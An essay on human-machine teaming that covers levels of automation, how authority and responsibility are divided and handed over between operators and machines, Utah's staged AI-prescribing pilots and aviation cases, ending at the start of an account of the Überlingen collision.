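# From Operator-Controlled Automation to Human-Machine Teams: Transparency, Authority and Responsibility

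## From supervised automation to human-machine teams

In human-machine teaming, people and machines depend on each other's contributions and adjust their division of work as they go. It grew out of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors a machine and intervenes when needed. Pilots, doctors, drivers, soldiers and users of AI agents (software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) now work at various points between the two. Someone who mostly watches can still be held responsible for a decision that the machine has in effect made. Engineers often propose transparency as the remedy, meaning that the machine discloses its state, aims, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty to the people who work with it. Researchers disagree about whether this gives people a larger part in decisions or mainly makes it easier to hold them to account.

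Suppose a surveillance drone is flying to photograph a bridge when its sensors detect an air-defence radar near its planned route. Under supervisory control, the operator (the person who directs, monitors or works with the machine while it is in use) drew the route before take-off, and the autopilot holds course, height and speed. The radar appears as a symbol on a map. The operator estimates the radar's range, picks a detour to the east, types in new waypoints and watches the drone fly them. If the operator is busy with another aircraft, the drone keeps flying toward the radar.

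In a human-machine team doing the same job, the software identifies the type of radar, compares three detours and recommends the eastern one, warning that its estimate of the radar's range is rough. The operator has heard over the radio that a friendly helicopter will use the eastern valley. The software has no data on the helicopter, so the operator enters this information, and the software recommends a western detour instead. The operator accepts, then lets the software make small corrections on the next leg while talking to the helicopter crew.

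Decision participation describes who gathers information, interprets it, proposes options, chooses one, acts on it and can stop the action. In the team version, the software has taken over most of the interpreting from the operator, along with proposing routes. The choice is harder to attribute, because the operator makes it from a list the software drew up and will probably never consider a route missing from that list. In both versions the software flies and the operator can stop it, but the team's operator has to understand the software's analysis to know when stopping is wise. The team's operator also has to supply facts the software needs while the plan can still change, which the operator did not do before.

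### Roles, levels and functions

The classic account of supervision comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In his strict definition, as Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo explain in *Human control of AI systems* (2024), a person gives a computer occasional commands and receives occasional feedback, while the computer runs a continuous loop of sensing and acting. The person has five roles, in sequence: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The drone operator plans by drawing the route, teaches by loading it, monitors the map, intervenes by typing in new waypoints, and learns by setting a wider safety margin for the next flight. Only monitoring and intervening take place while the machine is acting. The supervisor therefore does most of the thinking before take-off or after landing, but must stay ready to intervene throughout the flight, even though this may never be necessary.

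How much the machine does can vary widely within this scheme. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the drone.

| Level | What the computer does | The drone's detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | Flies the waypoints the operator typed in |
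| 2 | Helps to set out the options | Draws several detours |
| 3 | Helps to set out the options and suggests one | Draws several and highlights the eastern one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Shows only the eastern detour, for the operator to use or ignore |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves | Turns east once the operator accepts |
| 6 | Selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it | Turns east in a minute unless the operator cancels |
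| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports | Turns east and says so |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Turns east and logs the reason |
| 9 | Does the whole job and determines what to report | Turns east, with the software settling what the operator sees |
| 10 | Determines whether to act and whether to report | The software settles both the detour and the disclosure |

At level 5, the machine acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action. The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but if a distracted operator doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

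In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) compared four levels of the scale. They analysed data from 41 people, each of whom ran simulated surveillance missions with four drones and had to mark the soldiers in the drones' photographs as friendly, enemy or not a target. In the manual condition, the drone only found and photographed the soldiers. In the advice condition, a message added the software's opinion, and the person then picked the label. In the consent condition, the software selected the label in advance, and the person confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the software marked the target, and the person could review the mark afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues match this condition to level 7, so their "veto" is a right to correct something already done, and anyone comparing experiments on vetoes needs to check whether people could block an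 action or only correct it afterwards. The manual and advice conditions are three levels apart on the scale, yet they gave the person exactly the same duties, even though the software had a larger share in the judgment in the advice condition.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the drone team, sensing, analysis and flying are heavily automated, while the decision is left mostly to the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each arrangement first by its effects on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability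 and the consequences of its errors. They reasoned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Rebensky and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from this literature that designers can freely automate the gathering and analysis of information but should hold back on automating decisions and actions where mistakes could be devastating.

The rule is sensible, but it protects the human decision less than it seems to, because the software's analysis can determine what the operator decides. If the software has classified the radar as a decoy, an operator with full power to decide on a detour will see no reason for one.

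According to Tsamados and colleagues, Sheridan later described the ten levels as a rudimentary way of thinking about the subject that nobody should have treated as a guideline. Other critics object that the levels fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies' research review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also presents the arguments in their defence, which are that the levels can change from moment to moment and that they spell out what a vague word like "semi-autonomous" means. Both the scale and the four functions remain in use. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) starts from them to describe how authority varies between people and AI agents.

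### Why supervision fails

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." As automation becomes more advanced, the operator's remaining contribution becomes more crucial, because it consists of the tasks that designers could not automate. Yet the operator gets little practice. When the automation fails, the operator must take over all the work at once, which requires advanced thinking as well as manual skills the operator may no longer have.

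Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen, is usually lost first. The National Academies review gives several causes. People are poor at watching for rare events, especially in a system they trust. Automated systems often give little feedback about what they are doing, and people take in less when they are not doing the work themselves. Automation also frees them to do something else, which is often why an organisation bought it, so their attention is elsewhere when the fault appears.

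More reliable machines do not solve this, and may make it worse. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley uses the term "automation conundrum" for the way people overseeing automation become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over as it becomes more reliable and covers more of the work. Other researchers describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation gives better results when it works but worse results when it fails.

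Operators lose skill as well as awareness. Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which operators who seldom engage with a task lose their ability to do it, become less sensitive to warning signs and grow complacent, which makes another lapse more likely. Complacency can develop into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. Managers then see operators intervening badly and respond by automating more.

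Air France flight 447 shows how quickly this can become fatal. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall. All 228 people on board died. The pilots had manual control of an aircraft that could still fly, so Tsamados and colleagues' description of operators in such accidents as "powerless to act" fits their poor understanding of the situation better than the controls available to them.

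There are several ways to improve supervision without giving it up. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The National Academies review concludes that these levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to make up for being out of the loop. Periods of manual work help people keep their skills. Better displays also help, but not when the operator is looking at another screen.

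### Teams, authority and responsibility

A prominent definition of a team, which *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* quotes from O'Neill and colleagues, requires interdependent activities and outcomes, a distinct role for each member, and a common goal. It also requires people to recognise the machine as a team member. This last condition is awkward because a name and a friendly voice might win that recognition without changing who depends on whom. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports that people ascribe minds and intentions to machines with very little prompting. Mutual dependence is a more reliable test. The drone team meets it because the software relied on the operator for information about the helicopter, and the operator relied on the software to analyse the radar.

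People are comfortable depending on a partner only if they can easily understand and direct it, so designers of software agents commonly ask for observability, predictability and directability as well. A machine is observable if people can see its status, intentions and knowledge, predictable if they can rely on its behaviour when planning their own, and directable if they can change what it does. In a full team, the machine can also direct people. The drone software's warning that its range estimate is rough is an example of observability, and the switch to a western detour is an example of directability. Rebensky and colleagues note that a lack of these two properties is a main reason people do not see drones as teammates.

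A machine need not resemble a person to work in a team with people. McCarthy describes a stricter school, following Groom and Nass, which reserves the word "teammate" for partners that share mental models, trust one another and put the group's needs above their own. Others require a teammate to make decisions within some domain, cope with novel problems and coordinate with people. Some researchers prefer the comparison with working dogs. A search-and-rescue dog and its handler depend on each other completely, but they do not have equal authority.

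Authority is what an agent, human or machine, is permitted to decide or do, including the right to overrule another agent or change the division of work. Control is the actual power to influence what happens, and an agent can have much less control than authority. For example, a drone operator with the authority to cancel a turn has no control over it if the command must arrive within thirty seconds and the radio link takes forty seconds to deliver it.

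Responsibility covers four things. Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned in advance, such as checking every detour. Causal responsibility is how much a person's contribution determined the outcome. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for the outcome, and legal liability means being answerable for it in law. Suppose the operator approves a detour based on a wrong estimate of the radar's range, which no operator in that position could have checked, and a missile destroys the drone. Checking the detour was the operator's duty. But the approval added little to what the software had already determined, and blame seems misplaced, whatever a court might decide about liability. Tsamados and colleagues conclude more generally that if automation reduces what operators can do, their authority and responsibility should reflect the reduction. Organisations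 can easily reduce what operators are able to do without changing their duties.

### Joint agency or better tools

Tsamados and colleagues think that supervision fails altogether with foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on vast datasets for general use. A supervisor needs to know what normal behaviour looks like to spot a fault, and that is hard to define when a model's output can differ from one run to the next. The processing is too fast and too large in scale for a person to follow, and no display can show enough of it without overwhelming the operator. The models are also bad at flagging tasks they cannot do. Yet they depend on people more than older automation did, because someone has to write the instructions, check the output and try again. A scale that runs from human work to machine work has no obvious place for a system that is both highly automated and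 highly dependent on people.

Their alternative starts by distinguishing negative control, which corrects the system when something goes wrong, from positive control, in which people shape its behaviour throughout. They want to understand control as joint agency that people and machines produce together, rather than as something a person exercises from outside. For that, team members need a shared picture of the task and of each other's limits, good communication channels, the ability to commit to a course of action so that others can rely on it, and conventions built up by working together.

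This argument is strong against relying on supervision alone but weaker for teams, because unpredictability that makes an AI system hard to supervise is just as much of a problem in a teammate. Tsamados and colleagues largely concede this when they call the shared picture the most complicated requirement for foundation models to meet. They also acknowledge that research on teaming has mostly focused on performance and paid little attention to control, and that most of the 76 experiments in one review took place in laboratories and computer games. They add that supervision might return as the main approach if developers moved to more predictable kinds of AI. Some of their evidence is now dated. In 2024 they listed a lack of reasoning and planning among the obstacles, but Mirsky and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe agents that increasingly carry out extended workflows. Mirsky and colleagues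 also find, however, that users specify what they want done much more clearly than who may decide what along the way, and more capable agents do not solve that problem.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar failures. In the essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman recalls debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative on the user's behalf. Shneiderman wanted, and still wants, software that users can understand and control, arguing that people have to be able to anticipate what their machines will do because "they, not the machines, are responsible". Shneiderman blames designs that put autonomy first for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, among other disasters, and calls for "supertools" with visible controls,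 predictable results and the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a design can combine high automation with high human control, which is impossible on a single scale running from one to the other. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and aperture but lets the photographer choose the framing and the moment. A supertool for the drone might shade the radar's likely reach on the map and update the fuel estimate as the operator drags the route around, without ever proposing a route. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Shneiderman's book, questions whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or will only mislead people. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) warns that talk of teammates implies distributed agency, which makes it unclear who is responsible for the result.

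Defenders of teaming reply that Shneiderman confuses a machine that works as a teammate of humans with one that is as capable as a human teammate. McCarthy reports that they also find Shneiderman's favourite examples (cameras, satellite navigation, surgical robots) too simple for the work they have in mind. In an exchange excerpted in HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note*, Endsley, who defends the teammate metaphor, agrees that the AI of the time had no teammate-like qualities and asks what capabilities a future system would need.

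Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, still holds this view and applies it to AI agents, calling any computing machine "just a tool (or a supertool)". The information scientist Chirag Shah agrees that the machines are tools, but replies that a hammer does not change what its users believe they know, or blur who deserves credit and who is accountable. That seems right. The tool metaphor can understate a machine's influence on its user, but that influence is also a reason to fear a machine that presents itself as a colleague.

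Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Both sides would give the drone operator the final say and a clear view of what the software is doing. They differ over how much initiative the machine should take. One side wants it to interrupt, propose its own plans and argue for them, while the other thinks this would leave nobody sure who made the decision.

The teaming side's own standard of evidence is complementarity, which *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* describes as people and AI together achieving results that neither could achieve alone. McCarthy admits that measured examples are few and offers one from chemistry, in which human chemists were right about 66% of the time, the machine about 72%, and the two together about 76%. That is a real gain, but nobody had to take over quickly from a failing machine, so it is little evidence about control. Tsamados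 and colleagues ask for long trials in realistic settings. Shneiderman trusts weeks-long studies of people doing their own jobs, along with logs of failures and near misses. He would also want evidence that users could predict the machine's behavior and trace who did what.

One experiment could test both views. Researchers would put the same route-planning software behind a supertool's map and behind a teammate that proposes and argues, and occasionally feed it a wrong radar range. They would count how many bad routes the operators caught and check whether the operators' account of who chose each route matched the log. Shneiderman ought to moderate his position if the teammate's operators caught more errors and still gave an accurate account. If the map users did just as well, even when the situation changed in ways nobody had planned for, the case for joint agency would be much weaker.

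In practice, teaming and supervision can usually be combined. Xu and Gao (2023), in *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming*, point out that teaming does not give team members equal authority or responsibility, and they want humans in charge. Even Rebensky and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "teammates instead of tools", expected people to keep supervising drones for the foreseeable future. They therefore left levels 8 to 10 out of their experiment, and they expected the human operator to be responsible for mistakes. A drone operator who agrees on a detour with the software still sets the mission's limits, monitors the fuel and can call the aircraft home. Teaming adds discussion with the software to the supervisor's job, and the operator still needs the alertness and skill that automation weakens.

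## How authority is divided and handed over

When the drone operator lets the software make small corrections so that he or she can talk to the helicopter crew, the software controls part of the flying for a few minutes. Someone must have permitted this in advance, and someone has to end it. In 2012, vehicle ergonomics researcher Frank Flemisch and colleagues published a framework for such arrangements, drawing on their work with highly automated cars. It connects ability, authority, control and responsibility.

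### How the four concepts fit together

Authority is permission and control is actual power, as before. Ability means having the skill and resources to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Time is one of those resources, so an expert driver with a tenth of a second left to brake is no more able to avoid a crash than a beginner. People assign responsibility beforehand, to give someone a reason to act, and assess it afterwards, when they work out who should answer for the result.

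Ability makes control possible and authority makes it legitimate, but someone who has both can still sit and watch. Responsibility assigned in advance is supposed to prevent this. How much responsibility a person bears at the end depends on the original assignment and on what the person did with the controls. The framework's main rule is that the amounts should stay in proportion:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

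People should be held responsible only for the part of a task they have authority over, and no person or machine should have authority over a part they cannot handle. A machine's share of the responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind it.

Control fails when a person or machine has more authority than ability. For example, a lane-keeping system may be allowed to steer on roads whose markings its camera cannot detect, or a driver may have to take over with only half a second to react.

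A person whose responsibility exceeds their authority is in a double bind, an idea in the framework that comes from the safety researchers David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker. Suppose the drone's owner forbids operators to leave the software's route but holds them responsible for losing the aircraft. An operator who notices the radar can either obey, and perhaps lose the drone and take the blame, or save the drone by turning away and breaking the rule. More skill or attention would not help the operator avoid this choice. The engineer Amy Pritchett sees a legal and ethical gap of this kind in current aviation regulations, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*.

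If the owner lifted the ban, the operator would formally be free of the double bind, but couldn't use the new authority if the radar warning arrived ten seconds too late. The framework therefore includes ability as well, which makes the problem a triple bind. In the extreme case, the person remains fully responsible for a task done entirely by the machine.

Ability can also exceed authority, as when a car could brake by itself but has to wait for the driver. This is wasteful and tends to be unstable. People who rate their own abilities highly want authority to match, and observers often think that anyone who was able and free to help had a duty to do so.

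A handover can go wrong even when authority is divided in the right proportions, because the driver and the software may have different information about who is in control. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the software is set to leave the steering to the driver, nobody steers, and the car can crash. If both steer, their inputs conflict, which is annoying but easy to notice and correct. Pilots guard against both problems with a fixed exchange of words, in which one announces taking control and the other confirms it.

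An operator can do little about most of these mismatches during a flight. Designers, managers and regulators create them beforehand, and investigators judge them afterwards. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) extend the framework by adding autonomy and accountability and by placing the human-machine system inside organisations and societies.

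The framework shares a weakness with the ten levels of automation. Its diagrams divide control along one scale, so that the human and machine portions ideally add up to 100%. They therefore can't represent Shneiderman's camera, which combines high automation with high human control. The rule of proportion doesn't need the scale, though, and can be applied just as well by asking a set of questions about each part of a task.

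### Who may change the allocation

The framework also separates authority over a task from authority to change who has the task. A driver may have handed steering and speed to the car and still be the only one who can take them back. Or a driver may be steering by hand while the software has permission to take over at any moment. In both cases, describing only who is in control right now would be misleading.

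The person changes the division of work in adaptable allocation, and the machine changes it in adaptive allocation. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles in which Flemisch took part, combined the two. Drivers could choose among three modes, and normally the automation could only suggest a different one. But it could start a handover to the driver if conditions exceeded its limits or if it detected drowsiness or distraction. It could also take more control to brake in an emergency, or to bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the driver ignored repeated alarms.

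HAVEit's automation withdrew only after it detected signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or pedals, or a button press for a lower level of automation. Drivers kept the right to override emergency braking even when they had no time to use it well. The designers accepted this exception to their own rule because the law at the time required it.

Research so far mildly favours letting people make the changes. A 2021 survey by Gloria Calhoun, cited in the National Academies review, found that adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, task performance and people's preferences, though it drew on a small number of studies. People who make a change themselves can also prepare for it, but they may be too busy to make it. William Rouse, who pioneered the adaptive approach in the 1970s, pointed out that somebody with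 enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without one.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes experiments that support Rouse's concern. In one, where workload could rise suddenly without warning, letting people decide when control should switch worked less well than letting the computer decide. In another, tired participants were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to. But a third experiment found that people managed resources more efficiently when they made the decision themselves, and a fourth found a slight disadvantage when the computer made it.

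Operators can reduce the need for rushed decisions by delegating beforehand. With a playbook, the operator picks from a set of prepared behaviours, each of which leaves the machine some freedom in how to carry it out. The National Academies review reports that playbooks reduce workload, even in unpredictable conditions. Before take-off, a drone operator could authorise "avoid any new radar, but stay out of the eastern valley". The software would then turn away from a new radar without asking, because a human had already told it to. However, how well this works would depend on how well the operator had anticipated the situation, and the committee wants more research on whether people who delegate this way notice when they need to step in.

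### What triggers a handover

An adaptive system needs a trigger for handing over control, and the original trigger was the operator's workload. The system can estimate workload from heart rate, pupil size or declining performance, or predict it with a model of the operator. Inagaki notes that performance measures reveal an overload only after it has begun, that people differ in how much they can handle, and that not everybody wants to be monitored by sensors all day. A very sensitive trigger also causes rapid switching. In an experiment where a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance.

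Deadlines and critical events are easier to detect. The Aegis naval combat system has a mode in which it prepares a weapon automatically but an operator must press the fire button. In another mode, it defends the ship without an operator, for attacks that leave the operator too little time to respond. This kind of trigger is simple and predictable, but it doesn't depend on whether the operator is actually overloaded.

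Designers can also use a confidence trigger, which hands a task back to a person when the machine's estimate of its own reliability falls. Similarly, HAVEit made its highly automated mode unavailable when its sensors degraded. A confidence trigger fails when the machine's estimate is wrong, and Tsamados and colleagues observed that foundation models are bad at flagging tasks they cannot do. It can also hand back a task at a bad time, because the person may struggle with the same conditions that made the machine unreliable.

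The last trigger is incapacity, such as when a driver falls asleep or does not react to an alarm. An unconscious driver cannot give consent. The harder cases involve people who are awake and competent but have run out of time.

### Acting without consent

The best-known analysis of such a case concerns an aircraft speeding down a runway when an alert signals an engine failure. Below a speed called V1, the pilots should reject the take-off and brake. At or above V1, they should continue, take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. V1 depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. The pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to slow down.

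Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor can give a false alarm. The pilot can hesitate over whether to believe the alert, or can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may resemble an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the situation. Inagaki then compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides.

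Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate, because a pilot still weighing the alert has no time left to consent. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki therefore proved, under the model's assumptions, that neither full automation nor permanent human authority is best. This does not mean that the computer generally has better judgment, since even an expert's judgment is of little use if it comes too late to brake.

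Part of the difficulty comes from the display. "Engine failure" means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret the alert at a critical moment. A 2000 paper on the model showed that conventional warnings are ineffective at reducing accidents in rejected take-offs, and Inagaki called for a new interface that would also display "Go" or "Abort". But experiments that Inagaki and two colleagues had published in 1999 found that better displays alone could not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did. This result is evidence against relying on transparency to solve problems of authority. Such a display would also do more than inform the pilot, since a pilot who obeys "Abort" within a second has carried out the computer's decision.

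Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar argument about cars. When the vehicle in front brakes hard and the driver does not react, a warning prevents the crash only if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking also requires the computer to recognise both, but does not depend on the driver's response. If, purely for illustration, the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and the failure to brake 99% of the time, automatic braking prevents about 94% of these crashes. If drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, the warning system prevents about 75%.

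False alarms are also more dangerous when the system acts automatically, because braking hard on a clear road may cause a rear-end crash, whereas a mistaken warning is only a nuisance. Waiting for more data would reduce these mistakes, and automatic braking can wait longer than a warning can because it does not have to leave time for the driver to react.

In simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not readily accept a system that blocked a lane change they were trying to make, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but resent one that forbids what they want to do. As a compromise, they propose a steering wheel that stiffens but that a determined driver can still turn. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive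 Automation for Systems Safety*, had also cautioned that people might not accept automation that makes decisions under time pressure, even where safety requires it. The computer in the driving experiments never misread the traffic or the driver, so drivers on real roads might be less tolerant.

### When nobody answers

Most machines that ask for permission set some kind of deadline, and their designers have to choose what happens if it passes in silence. Under an approval rule, the machine does nothing. If it was right, that is a mistake. Let p be the chance that the machine is right and C0 the cost of wrongly not acting, so that the expected cost of silence is p × C0. Under a veto rule the machine acts, which is a mistake if it was wrong. With C1 as the cost of wrongly acting, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. The veto rule is better when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C0, which is the same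 as

p > C1 / (C0 + C1)

The table applies this to two invented examples of proposals from the drone's software. The first is to turn away from a radar, where failing to turn could lose the aircraft and turning needlessly wastes some fuel. The second is to take a shortcut across an airliner corridor, which could save a little fuel but could also cause a collision. The software is right 90% of the time in both cases.

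| | Turn away from the radar | Cross the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly not acting (C0) | 100 | 5 |
| Cost of wrongly acting (C1) | 5 | 100 |
| Veto rule is better if p is above | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Expected cost of silence, approval rule | 90 | 4.5 |
| Expected cost of silence, veto rule | 0.5 | 10 |

The software should turn away from the radar unless somebody objects, but it should enter the corridor only if somebody agrees, even though it is equally accurate in both cases. A single permission setting for the whole aircraft would be wrong for one of the two decisions. Inagaki's take-off case is similar, except that the consequences of acting and waiting change with every second on the runway.

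Among other simplifications, the model takes silence as given, but the rule itself may affect how often operators answer. Suppose the software is right about the corridor 97% of the time. The veto rule now has the lower expected cost per silence, 3 against 4.85 for the approval rule. But if operators answer 80% of requests for approval and only 50% of notices they could veto, and are always right when they answer, the approval rule has the lower expected cost per proposal, 0.97 against 1.5.

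The value of p is also uncertain. Operators may fall silent because something unusual is happening, and the software may be less accurate then than it is on average. Silence can also mean that the radio link has failed. There may be a third option, such as circling until somebody answers, which would often work better than either rule.

The formulas also don't cover responsibility. Under a veto rule, the log records an operator who was busy with another aircraft as not having objected. By the rule of proportion, a right to object that the operator had no time to use should not make them responsible for the outcome. Most of the responsibility should go to whoever chose the rule and set the deadline.

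Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a nuclear reactor emergency in which operators have to shut off the coolant in a particular pipe. The simulation compared automation that waits for approval, automation that allows time for a veto, and automation that acts and then reports. The veto arrangement finished soonest on average, but acting and then reporting put the least mental load on the operators.

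### Simulating changes in authority

Recent work tries to make authority vary continuously. In October 2025, Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a human planner and an AI system that learn from each other while they assess a hypothetical cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences. The planner and the AI have one hour to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. In the model, the AI's authority changes at the rate

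k1 × trust + k2 × shared awareness − k3 × uncertainty

with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. Putting in these values gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18, so authority begins by rising.

For the first half hour, the two sides learn, trust grows, and the AI gains authority. Trust then collapses, and the AI abruptly loses its authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the hour, about 26 minutes, and the simulated team has to delay, replan, or abandon the attack.

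Maathuis and Cools regard this as evidence that their model is effective, because it reproduces behaviour that military doctrine expects, including the withdrawal of authority under uncertainty, but that withdrawal is already written into the equation. Some of the decline in the score is also built in, since military advantage in the model partly depends on how much authority the AI has. This is odd for a legal test, because taking authority away from the AI makes the attack itself look less worthwhile.

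A simulation like this can reveal hard-to-foresee consequences of its assumptions. Here, trust fell faster than the model's built-in oversight could reduce the AI's authority, so the adjustment came as a sudden drop. Designers of a real system could rerun the model with a slower or stricter rule to study that risk. The simulation cannot show that officers' trust behaves this way, because Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers for a single imagined case and no people took part. An experiment with real planners would have to measure how quickly trust changes and whether the planners notice changes in the AI's authority.

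### Authority extended by stages in Utah

Authority can also change over months, based on a track record. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, and the company's clinicians handle anything else.

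The doctors' role shrinks in three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

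The first stage is an approval rule. The second stage does not give doctors a veto, because the patient may have used the cream before any doctor reads the file. By the third stage, most prescriptions involve no doctor's judgment, and the sample checks the system rather than protecting each patient. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 20 were wrong, a 10% sample would catch two of them on average, and in about one month in eight it would catch none.

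Acne is a sensible place to try this, since mistakes with creams are usually minor and reversible. But meeting the conditions for advancing is weaker evidence than it appears. Seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Fadul also cites more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand, but these are better evidence of accuracy than of what happens to patients who use the treatment. The doctors' agreement with the AI also means less if they review a prescription it has already written, because automation bias would raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would have some doctors prescribe from the same photographs and questionnaires without seeing the AI's answer.

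Other Utah pilots use different steps. Doctronic's system, which renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, started in January 2026 under an agreement with the state (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Restarting the count for each class is prudent, because a good record with blood-pressure pills is little evidence of how the system will handle insulin. In Legion Health's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests that doctors review beforehand, then more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The higher standard for the second group makes sense, because an error may already have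 reached the patient by the time a doctor reviews it.

In all these schemes, the AI can gain authority to prescribe but never authority to change who prescribes. The reviewing doctors also don't decide when their own role shrinks, although their disagreements count. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant such an agreement alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the profession. Nolla's contract with the office, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm to patients. That follows the rule of proportion fairly well, since the company has most of the ability to find and fix faults.

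In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, told KSL that board members had helped develop the plan for the acne pilot.

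## Who prevails when machine and crew disagree: cases from aviation

Doctors in the Utah pilot programmes review the AI's prescriptions over days or weeks. A flight crew that disagrees with its aircraft may have only seconds, so someone has to decide beforehand which of them prevails. In 2002, the rules for airliners on a collision course left this unclear, and 71 people died when two of them collided. The designers of the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system let the machine prevail, but only in the last few seconds before a predicted crash. Boeing let software move the tail of the 737 MAX and did not mention that software in the pilots' manual.

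### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. One was a Tupolev airliner from Moscow with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots. A single controller in Zurich was handling both.

Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a traffic alert and collision avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to work out their distance and height. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look out for it. If a collision still threatens, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate these instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

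Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders. The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before impact | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
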